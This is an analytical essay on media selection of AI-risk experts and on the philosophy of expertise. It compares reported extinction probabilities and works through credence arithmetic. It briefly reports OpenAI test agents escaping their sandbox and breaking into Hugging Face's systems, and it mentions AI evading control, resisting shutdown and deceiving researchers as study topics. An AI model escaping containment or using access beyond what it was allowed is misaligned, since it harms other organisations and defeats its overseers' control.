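# Who Counts as an Expert on AI Risk: Media Selection, Platforms and Credibility When Researchers Disagree

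## What prominent researchers disagree about, and the problem this sets for everyone else

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently disempower it, and some of those who disagree most sharply helped to build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun thinks the warnings are overblown. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls LeCun the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

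Most people cannot check the reasoning on either side. Scientists who won the same prize for the same work have come to opposite conclusions, so people cannot decide whom to believe from the prize alone.

### The public positions

The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning drew 164.8 million views within days, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says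 more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of BBC Newsnight put that figure to Hinton. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, she asked whether he too would put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%. He answered that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. The figure widely reported as Hinton's therefore came from Derbyshire's question.

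Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that it is unacceptable to deploy models that people could turn against others or that could evade human control, and that such models are "on the horizon". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the remark. LeCun told Forlini he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Neither remark included a percentage. The phrase "zero concerns" in Forlini's headline refers, in the article, to a run of recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

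Reporters often contrast the researchers' figures with those of two chief executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, told CBS that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

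| Speaker | Date and occasion | Event | Time span | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | NDTV Profit |
| Hubinger | September 2026, post on X | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | CBS News |
| Bengio | March 2026, Canada's House of Commons | Models that people could misuse or that evade human control | "On the horizon" | None given | International Business Times |
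| LeCun | 1 October 2026, Fortune | AI wipes out humanity | None given | None given; not worried "at all" | Forlini |
| Huang | September 2026, CBS | AI destroys the world | Until 2030 | 0% | Tom's Hardware |
| Amodei | 2025, Axios event | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Hindustan Times |

### Figures that do not answer the same question

According to Tom's Hardware, Huang was replying to Hubinger. But Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and Huang's forecast stops in 2030, so the two views are compatible. Huang's date fits Coxon's warning better, although Coxon had said only that AI *could* kill everyone by then. Journalists also mix up these periods. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the danger period as "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text, which end about six years apart.

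Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's figure of over 10% also estimate different events, because things can go really badly and still leave people alive. Hindustan Times describes attacks that bring down power grids or financial systems, and also people gradually handing over control to machines until they can no longer direct their own future. Even p(doom), Silicon Valley shorthand for a person's probability of such an outcome, doesn't specify which event is meant. Tom's Guide defines it as the probability of a catastrophe severe enough to *threaten* human survival, without giving a time frame.

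Some estimates also have hidden conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that *if* companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Someone who expects such systems to be fifty years off, or expects the methods to change first, could agree and still think extinction by 2036 very unlikely. International Business Times nonetheless presents Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a 10–25% range from Amodei and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as different estimates of the same claim. They concern the same claim only if one reduces it, as the article does, to the statement that the default course is not safe.

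Hinton's estimate of 10–20% has been reported as the probability of three different outcomes. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* says he gave NDTV that range for "catastrophic harm" and called it a gut feeling. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) describes it as the chance of societal collapse. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his Guardian interview, gives the same range for human extinction over the coming decades. Collapse and catastrophic harm include outcomes that people survive, so one would expect them to be much more probable than extinction. Either Hinton does not separate the three, or reporters have paraphrased one loose estimate in different ways.

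Yudkowsky and Soares report a much higher figure on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they write that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. They campaign for one side, and this is their report of his view. The two figures might still be consistent, as the word "independent" suggests, because a person can reach one number by his own reasoning and state a lower one in public after allowing for colleagues who disagree.

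Hinton's time span has also shortened. He told Newsnight that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, as Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports. If his percentage applies to that time span, an unchanged 10% is now a much stronger claim, because it puts the same risk within a third of the time or less.

In August, Hinton told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess", Scribner notes. According to 凤凰网, he said in the Guardian interview that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen; nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. His 10% is therefore better read as an emphatic way of calling the risk serious than as a measurement that another researcher's 5% or 20% would contradict.

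The disagreement is about more than words. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton told NDTV that the episode was a stark warning, given how quickly the agents are getting smarter. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The two men largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about whether competent engineering will remain enough as the systems become more capable, and a newspaper reader has no way to work out who is right.

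### The novice/2-expert problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named this predicament the novice/2-expert problem. A layperson hears two putative experts contradict each other and must decide which of them, if either, to trust more. The novice has no opinions of his own in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them. A scientist judging a colleague is better placed, since she can start by comparing the colleague's views with her own. Some philosophers hold that people may take one another's word unless they have a reason not to, but that principle doesn't help here because the experts' claims cannot both be true.

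Goldman explains why it is hard for a novice to settle a dispute between experts by listening to their arguments. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which belong to the field and whose truth a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which lie outside it and which a novice may be able to check. A novice may be able to check that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but not whether a better sandbox would hold a far more capable system, and the case on either side rests largely on esoteric claims like the latter. A novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and won't know most of the rebuttals a specialist would raise.

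The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks it need not be. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for her conclusion may still have reasons of his own to believe that hers are good, or better than her rival's. Similarly, a juror with no independent knowledge of who committed a crime can come to trust one eyewitness over another by finding out whether each was at the scene and how well each can see. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence about experts, including their track records, but claims only that a novice can sometimes obtain it.

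Yudkowsky and Soares give their readers nearly the opposite advice. They recommend studying the arguments on both sides, whose quality they think is mostly evident, and treating any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought. The advice has some merit, since any careful reader can assess parts of the case. But Yudkowsky and Soares are parties to the dispute, and a reader persuaded by one side still does not know how a competent opponent would reply.

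They also argue that the disagreement itself is a mark of an immature field, since two of the three Turing laureates are outspoken about the danger and the third is outspokenly dismissive. By comparison, they say, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have granted that nuclear war threatened global catastrophe. The inference seems sound as far as it goes, but it weakens confident forecasts on both sides, including the forecast that everyone will die. Scribner quotes Huang's complaint to the podcaster Ezra Klein that the 10% is "not grounded on science", which is close to Hinton's own remark that nobody knows how to make the estimate. Hinton sees that ignorance as a reason for caution, while Huang thinks people should stop quoting numbers because of it.

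Goldman's R* is a kind of higher-order evidence, the philosophers' term for evidence about how reliable a speaker or a judgement is. LeCun's decades of building neural networks and Huang's interest in selling chips are examples. They affect how much weight a listener should give each man's word, but they aren't direct evidence about what AI systems will do, as a test in which a model resists being shut down would be. For a novice, higher-order evidence may be most of the evidence available.

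### Credence and the likelihood ratio

How much a speaker's word should count can be put in numbers. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of making it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of making it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1 the observation is no evidence either way. The rule for revising a credence is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true over the probability that it is false:

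odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A listener might start with a credence of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, that present training methods will fail to keep a superhuman system under human control. An expert then affirms this claim. If experts like her affirm such claims two times in three when they are true and one time in three when they are false, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2. The listener's odds become 2 to 4, and the credence rises to 33%.

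A second expert, who is equally reliable and formed his view independently, then denies the claim. Experts like him deny true claims one time in three and false ones two times in three, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The odds fall back to 1 to 4 and the credence to 20%. A novice who knows only that two equally reliable experts disagree therefore has the same credence as before either of them spoke.

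Higher-order evidence can shift the listener's credence even if he learns nothing more about training methods. Suppose he learns that the second expert would have denied the claim whatever the facts, because the expert's job depends on it. The denial was then certain whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 33%. The same arithmetic applies to a speaker who would sound the alarm whatever the facts.

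Much of the public quarrel consists of attempts to push an opponent's ratio towards 1 by questioning their motives. Hinton told NDTV that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. Huang told CBS that people who predict the end of the world must have ulterior motives, perhaps political ones or a wish for attention. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Such remarks may be true and relevant to how much weight a speaker's testimony deserves, but a speaker with a motive can still be right.

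No evidence could change a credence of exactly 0%, because the formula updates odds by multiplying them, and zero odds stay at zero. Huang presumably means that the chance is negligible.

### Why it matters who was chosen

The listener in the example came across the two experts by chance, but in practice somebody picks the experts an audience hears. International Business Times presents five people who say that superhuman AI could end the species: Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Coxon and Hubinger. A writer looking for five such people would find them whether nine in ten researchers agreed with them or one in ten. The line-up therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of how researchers in general are divided, as would an article that gathered five sceptics. Surveys of researchers are meant to avoid this problem. Selection does not change the quality of the five people's arguments.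 It also need not mislead, since if a host picked guests for the accuracy of their past forecasts, the choice of guests would itself give the audience useful higher-order evidence.

Other criteria seem to matter more. A column in the Financial Express sets out the views of twelve named people side by side. Six run companies, four are or recently were researchers at AI companies, one is President Trump, and the last is Hinton. Most of them are there because of a job they hold or have just quit, though a reader could take the twelve for a cross-section of informed opinion.

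Coxon's case shows that a single source can give testimony of very different worth on different questions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, calls him "the media darling of the moment" and rejects his forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but still defends him as a witness. Coxon spent about three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic, so he can presumably say what many people there think. Marcus argues that Coxon lacks the expertise to judge whether those people are right about the fate of humanity, and complains that the media too rarely make this distinction.

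Hinton told the makers of a new documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it, according to *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. He earned that reputation by working out how neural networks can learn, and interviewers now rely on it when they ask him about human extinction.

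## What expertise on AI risk would consist of

Hinton knows how neural networks learn. Whether he is also an expert on human extinction depends on what makes someone an expert, which philosophers disagree about.

### Definitions of an expert

Goldman distinguishes reputational experts, whom many people believe to be experts, from objective experts, who are experts whether or not anyone has noticed. An objective expert in a field has more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people do, or fewer false ones. This comparison isn't enough by itself, because most people may have many false beliefs about the field, and someone with slightly fewer can still know very little. Goldman therefore also requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs about the field, though he admits this threshold is vague. The expert must also be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions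 correctly.

The definition is hard to apply when experts disagree. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers chiefly want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. If two people hold strongly opposed views on the primary questions, the one who is largely wrong is not an expert in the strong sense, however much he has read. Goldman allows that people who know only the secondary questions thoroughly are experts in a weak sense. So if the primary question is whether AI will destroy humanity, Hinton and LeCun can hardly both be experts in the strong sense, and nobody can yet say which of them is. Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe is testimony on a secondary question.

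The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, objects that having true beliefs is the wrong test of expertise. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but quickly gets answers to mathematical questions from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's mathematical beliefs are almost always true, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that an expert needs more evidence than most people have, better skills for reasoning from it, and enough competence as a result. Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, also defines expertise by evidence and skills, but he tolerates more error. He counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. On Ballantyne's account, Hinton and LeCun could both be experts even though one of them would be badly wrong.

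A listener wants an expert in Goldman's sense, someone likely to be right. But beforehand she can look into what a speaker has studied and whether he has the skills to interpret it, which is closer to Ballantyne's account.

All three philosophers make expertise relative to a domain. Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which may be far narrower than a university department. Grundmann also makes expertise relative to a time, since Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own day but would not be one now. "AI expert" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which questions about AI the person can answer, and as of when.

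### Doing the work, discussing it, and straying from it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), sorts experts by what they can do. People with contributory expertise can add to the science itself, while people with interactional expertise know enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who can. Collins noticed that he had interactional expertise after years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether physicists understood the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins was not a physicist and took his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he knew enough to sustain the discussion.

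In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) the two sociologists make the stronger claim that a person who spends long enough talking with a field's practitioners can come to understand their practice as well as they do, for the purpose of technical judgements, without being able to carry it out. They call the boldest version of this claim a conjecture that may be wrong, and they suspect that such understanding decays when the person loses touch with practitioners. They also warn against an "interactional expertise lite", in which people use the term to justify contributing to a technical debate before anyone has established that they have the expertise.

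Reading alone does not produce it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the sociologists' classification, places "primary source knowledge" a step lower. Someone with this knowledge has read a field's literature but may not know what its researchers consider important. A journalist or a minister's adviser who has read fifty papers on AI safety may well have only this kind of knowledge.

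According to Collins and Evans, a scientist has no special technical authority outside her own specialism and counts there as a member of the general public. Outsiders, including scientists from other specialisms, learn about a dispute from condensed accounts, so they tend to become certain before the specialists do. Collins and Evans call this "distance lends enchantment".

Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. Ballantyne doesn't object to people investigating questions beyond their competence, only to their holding confident opinions on them.

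The charge of epistemic trespassing assumes that the field's boundary is in the right place. The economics blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define it, and with AI risk the answer could settle the dispute in advance. If the field is AI safety, LeCun is the trespasser, but if it is machine learning, many safety researchers with a background in philosophy are. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, because trespassers often have relevant skills and evidence. They add that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. That seems a better test for a physicist or an economist who speaks about AI than which department they work in.

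### Five questions inside one

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is also a hybridized question, and it contains at least five other questions.

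| Question | Training or experience that bears on it | What that background leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will capabilities grow? | Building and training large models, measuring what they can do, the economics of chips and electricity | Whether a more capable system would do harm |
| Will systems pursue harmful goals? | Alignment research, experiments on how training shapes behaviour, study of the inner workings of networks | Whether such a system could escape or overpower anyone |
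| Will safeguards hold? | Computer security, safety engineering, testing systems by attacking them | What future systems will be capable of |
| How could an attack succeed? | Biosecurity, cyber operations, military planning, running power grids | Whether an AI system would attempt it |
| How will institutions respond? | Government, regulation, diplomacy, economics, the history of dangerous technologies | How the systems work |

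No profession trains people to answer all five questions. An alignment researcher may know a lot about goals and something about capabilities, but have no idea how a health ministry behaves in the first week of an epidemic. The importance of each question also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A terrorist who uses an AI system to design a pathogen supplies the harmful goal himself, so in that case alignment research matters less and biosecurity matters more. If people gradually hand over control to AI systems, there may be no attack, and much depends on institutions.

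Simple arithmetic shows how little a single specialism can settle. Suppose that a catastrophe of one particular kind happens only if all five things go badly. Its probability is then the product of five probabilities, each of which takes for granted that the earlier steps have already gone wrong:

P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Someone who gives each of the five steps a 50% probability gets a total of about 3%, while someone who gives each step 90% gets 59%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of nearly twenty. If an alignment researcher convinced the first person that harmful goals were certain, his total would rise only to about 6%, because he would still put the other four steps at 50%. An expert who showed that one step was practically impossible would bring the total close to zero.

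Specialists who dismiss the danger would also have to rule out every other route to catastrophe, so this is less of an advantage for them than it looks. The steps also depend on one another. A system capable enough to worry about would probably be better than today's systems at getting past safeguards, so anyone who bases their estimates of the later steps on today's systems will set those probabilities too low.

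Physics World quotes Collins as saying that no expert in a big scientific collaboration can have every technical skill the work requires. Managers of such projects rely on interactional expertise and on what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, which is experience of contributing to a related science. Bengio is in much the same position as chair of the International AI Safety Report. But a review of the sociologists' book in American Scientist objects that their scheme works when one specialty is unquestionably relevant, and less well when many specialties compete. The second case describes AI risk fairly well, since people who disagree about the answer often also disagree about which field is relevant.

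### The argument from achievement

When an interviewer asks a pioneer of deep learning about extinction, the usual reason is that he built the technology and so must know how dangerous it is. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun built the technology behind today's AI.
2. People who build a technology understand it better than others do.
3. People who understand a technology best are the best judges of its dangers.
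4. So these three are the best judges of the dangers of AI.

The forum essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* examines this line of thought after a remark by Hinton won over its author's sceptical friend. It largely grants the first premise. Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, the procedure a network uses to reduce its errors, and co-wrote the 2012 paper that set off the current boom. Bengio's group brought the attention mechanism to machine translation, a step towards the design of today's language models. But the essay credits the three with only one big paper in the five years before it appeared, and considers them less authoritative on how the newest models work than the people who build them. Grundmann observes that awards mostly reflect past expertise. He gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

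The strongest support for the second premise is that the pioneers were once proved right when most of their field disagreed with them. Most researchers then favoured symbolic AI, programs that manipulate explicit rules, but the pioneers kept working on neural networks through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. According to the essay, they were probably right for the wrong reason. They liked neural networks because brains are made of neurons, whereas the networks probably succeed because they form rich mathematical representations. A reader replied that the pioneers copied the brain because it was so capable, and did find something capable. This seems a reasonable defence.

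In the exchange that followed, the essay's author pointed out that Hinton was still looking for brain-like learning methods in 2022, and that he grew worried when he concluded that backpropagation would outperform any of them. If that is right, his alarm began with a technical judgement about learning methods, his own subject. That judgement is about capabilities, not about how people would lose control or whether they could prevent it.

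Building a neural network also teaches engineers less about how it works than building a bridge would, because they train the network instead of designing it part by part. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI companies do not understand the inner workings of what they make.

The third premise is the weakest. Knowledge of networks bears on the first question in the table and on part of the second. Even there the record is mixed. The essay notes that the pioneers, like almost everyone, failed to foresee how quickly AI would advance in the three to five years before the essay was written. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Who are the real AI experts?*, would look instead to national security specialists, who deal with serious threats all the time and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society. He asks how many of them had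 resigned to sound the alarm about AI, and says he had seen no flood of protests.

The silence of security officials is poor evidence about how dangerous AI is. They might have kept quiet because they had examined the danger and found it slight, or because they had never examined it. If they never examined it, their silence is about equally likely whether the danger is serious or slight.

Cowen's better point is that much of the disagreement is about society more than software. He believes that decentralised social systems are fairly robust and that intelligence is far from the dominant factor in social affairs, so even very impressive AI would probably lack some of the skills needed to destroy or enslave people. Working on neural networks gives nobody special authority on either claim. Cowen acknowledges that these are his priors, the assumptions he brings to the evidence. He asks who the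 experts would be in a debate over whose priors are more realistic, but doesn't name any.

The essay concludes that the three pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, that any single expert deserves less weight on AI risk than on most other problems, and that the friend changed their view too much. That is about right for questions about capabilities, but it probably gives the pioneers too much weight on questions about governments. LeCun shared in the pioneers' achievement, so it supports his reassurances as much as it supports Hinton's warnings.

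### Whether anyone can be an expert here

The essay goes further and says that the domain has no real experts, at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. Grundmann's account allows for this. The phrenologist Franz Gall knew more about reading character from skulls than almost anyone else of his time, but he was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge character that way. The best-informed person on AI risk might likewise fall short of any reasonable threshold for expertise.

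Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools of psychology, one of which stressed the errors of professionals and the other their skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. *Expertise*, an online chapter on their work, describes a predictable environment as one with a stable relationship between the cues people see and the outcomes that follow. In practice, learning these regularities requires feedback that comes often and soon enough for people to correct themselves. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* traces a consensus, from James Shanteau (1992) through Kahneman and Klein, that expertise in decision making exists, but only under specifiable conditions.

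Researchers cannot learn to predict human extinction from experience, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to learn from it. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right about rain, but AI researchers have never observed a civilisation building superhuman machines.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi is even more sceptical in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He argues that expert judgements under uncertainty are often no better than those of novices, and cites experiments in which judges, physicians and professional philosophers showed much the same biases as everyone else. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. Such a source would still provide weak evidence. If a speaker affirms true claims 55% of the time and false ones 45% of the time, her affirming a claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which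 would raise a credence from 20% to 23%. Mizrahi's evidence also comes from very different tasks, and findings about sentencing judges may not apply well to people who test software every day.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a good theory can make up for missing experience. Physicists, for example, could calculate what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had exploded one. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superhuman system would do, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the split among scientists to this lack. They argue that AI companies can grow more powerful systems without understanding them, so the field's immaturity is not reassuring. In most technologies it would be, they say, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb.

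The point about growing systems seems sound and worrying. The split is weaker evidence of immaturity than they suggest, because a question that combines several fields can divide experts even if each field is mature. Physicists who agreed completely about how a warhead works could still disagree about whether governments would ever launch one.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey separates two worries that disagreement among experts raises. The first is that experts may not exist, because expertise requires knowledge, and people who are equally likely to be right lose their claim to knowledge when they contradict each other. She sketches two replies. The disputants may still know the answers to secondary questions, and one side may in fact be reliably right. The second worry is that outsiders cannot tell who the experts are, because they have no independent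 check that both sides accept. Listeners face this second problem with Hinton and LeCun, and the replies to the first don't solve it.

Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers instead of authorities. An adviser's word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, and a listener can judge how well the adviser explains the subject and answers objections. Lackey describes an oncologist who, relying only on a colleague's word, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but she cannot answer questions about it. A chief executive who repeats a probability heard from his safety team would be in the same position.

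Grundmann doubts that good explanations are much evidence of expertise, since a quack may argue as fluently as a real expert and people have successfully taught astrology. He has a point, because a speaker can pass Lackey's test and still be wrong, though the test can expose speakers who have no grounds for what they assert.

A better reason for hope is that parts of the question do provide feedback. Anyone who predicts what next year's models will be able to do can check the prediction next year. Security engineers learn that a safeguard has failed when something gets through it, as OpenAI's did in July. Alignment researchers can test whether a present-day model deceives them or resists being shut down. There is less feedback on attacks and institutions, though past epidemics, cyberattacks and attempts at regulation provide some. People can therefore become experts on parts of AI risk in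 the ordinary way. But they cannot yet learn from experience whether the patterns they find in today's systems will persist in far more capable ones, which is what Hinton and LeCun disagree about.

### Four cases

A pioneer of deep learning who has read little safety research has contributory expertise on the networks themselves, and his opinion about how fast capabilities will grow deserves more weight than a layperson's. He could probably follow any paper on harmful goals in AI systems, but until he reads some, he is one of Collins and Evans's nearby outsiders, who become certain too soon. This applies whether he predicts catastrophe or dismisses it. He could follow an example that Ballantyne describes. When scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of their science to judge the claim. According to Ballantyne, few others in that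 debate have done the same.

The sociologists Collins and Evans do not think expertise requires a certificate, so a self-taught writer who has spent two decades on AI risk could qualify. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, local sheep farmers knew things about the sheep and the land that government scientists did not. The scientists were reluctant to listen, but Collins and Evans hold that the farmers were experts despite lacking the title. Long experience is not enough, since an astrologer may have just as much. Their rough test is whether a person's knowledge is continuous with that of the scientists at the centre of the subject.

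If the writer has only read papers, he has primary source knowledge. But if he has argued with alignment researchers for years and they have built on his ideas, he may well have contributory expertise on the question of goals. Goldman's requirement that his answers be true is harder to meet, because the systems he wrote about did not exist for most of those two decades and he had little chance to discover his mistakes. He has more chance now, and a listener could ask what he expected of systems like today's before anyone had built them.

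A security engineer gets the best feedback of the four. She has contributory expertise on safeguards and on some kinds of attack, and she is better placed than many AI researchers to judge LeCun's claim that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly designed. She can't tell from her training whether a future system will try to escape. She has also learned her trade largely against human attackers, so she would be extrapolating if she said the same defences will stop something much more capable.

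A forecaster with a strong record may have no contributory expertise on any of the five questions. He somewhat resembles Max, since much of what he knows about AI comes from specialists, and to that extent Grundmann would not call him an expert. That need not matter to a novice who only wants a reliable answer, just as it need not matter to someone asking Max a mathematical question. But Max relied on one friend who was always right, while the forecaster has to weigh informants who contradict each other. He can offer skill in doing that, but he earned his record on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to forecasting human extinction.

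## How journalists choose whom to quote

A deep learning pioneer, a self-taught writer, a security engineer and a forecaster would each be worth asking about a different part of AI risk. A reporter who needs a quote within the hour rarely has time to work out which part to ask each of them about, and may not be able to. Jon Kåre Time, a Norwegian science journalist, writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025) that journalists often lack the competence to judge directly whether an expert's claims are valid. He came to the subject while covering Covid-19, when scientists often disagreed.

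### From the deadline to the quotation

Time imagines a reporter working alone on a Sunday who must quickly write an article about new dietary guidelines. He says the reporter will most likely call someone publicly known for having opinions on the subject. Reporters covering the war in Ukraine benefit from having military academy colonels and political scientists on speed dial. A reporter's contact list therefore consists largely of people who have answered the phone before.

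For the Reuters Institute's 2019 factsheet *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues interviewed British technology journalists about how they choose sources. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may not say anything usable, whereas a proven source quickly supplies an interesting quote. One journalist admitted that reporters, especially in broadcasting, find someone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well" and then stick with that person for perhaps too long. Some interviewees at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards topics that had drawn readers before.

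German research has reached similar conclusions. According to earlier work by Nölleke, summarised in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, newsrooms value experts mainly for their reliability, prominence, attractiveness and concise way of speaking. Nölleke mentions knowledge of the subject only briefly.

Press offices make some people easier to find than others. One of the British journalists estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did it regularly. Many universities cannot match the press offices of large companies. Groups that warn about AI also pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has funded 30 media projects since last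 year and plans to spend $100,000 a month. That money goes to online content creators, though, and some of their videos never mention the direst forecasts.

Reporters also find people to quote in each other's articles. Some told the Reuters Institute team that they reused quotations from other outlets, which a tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A researcher who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in several more.

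Habits like these can make one researcher famous even if she knows no more than her colleagues. Suppose that two equally knowledgeable researchers have each appeared in one article, and that every later reporter picks one of them with a probability equal to her share of the articles so far. Each has an even chance of being picked first, and whoever is picked then has a two in three chance of being picked next. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, every split of the coverage is equally likely, so one of the two has at least 90% of it in one case out of five. Real reporters have other reasons for their choices, but the example shows that a press corps can settle on a few names without anyone planning it, and without having found the best people.

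An expert's warning also gets more attention if it fits a story the media are already covering. Fortune (2026) uses this to explain why Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted so much attention. Many Americans were angry about data centres by September 2026, whereas there was no public backlash for Hinton to build on when he quit in May 2023.

Quoting a source partly replaces checking the claim. Time cites the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that journalists in effect use quotations as evidence. The source makes the assertion and carries the burden of proof, so the reporter doesn't have to decide whether it is true. For example, a newspaper can print that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if Hinton said something similar.

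### Prominence and standing in the field

The Reuters Institute team also checked whether the academics who appear in the news are the ones their colleagues cite most. They searched Google Scholar for people with academic email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as their field, and took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 in the US. They then counted how often each name appeared alongside AI keywords in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019.

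| Group | Share of news mentions | Share of academic citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned, UK | 76.9% | 9.1% |
| Ten most mentioned, US | 70% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited, UK | 7.5% | 27.4% |
| Ten most cited, US | 3.6% | 20.2% |
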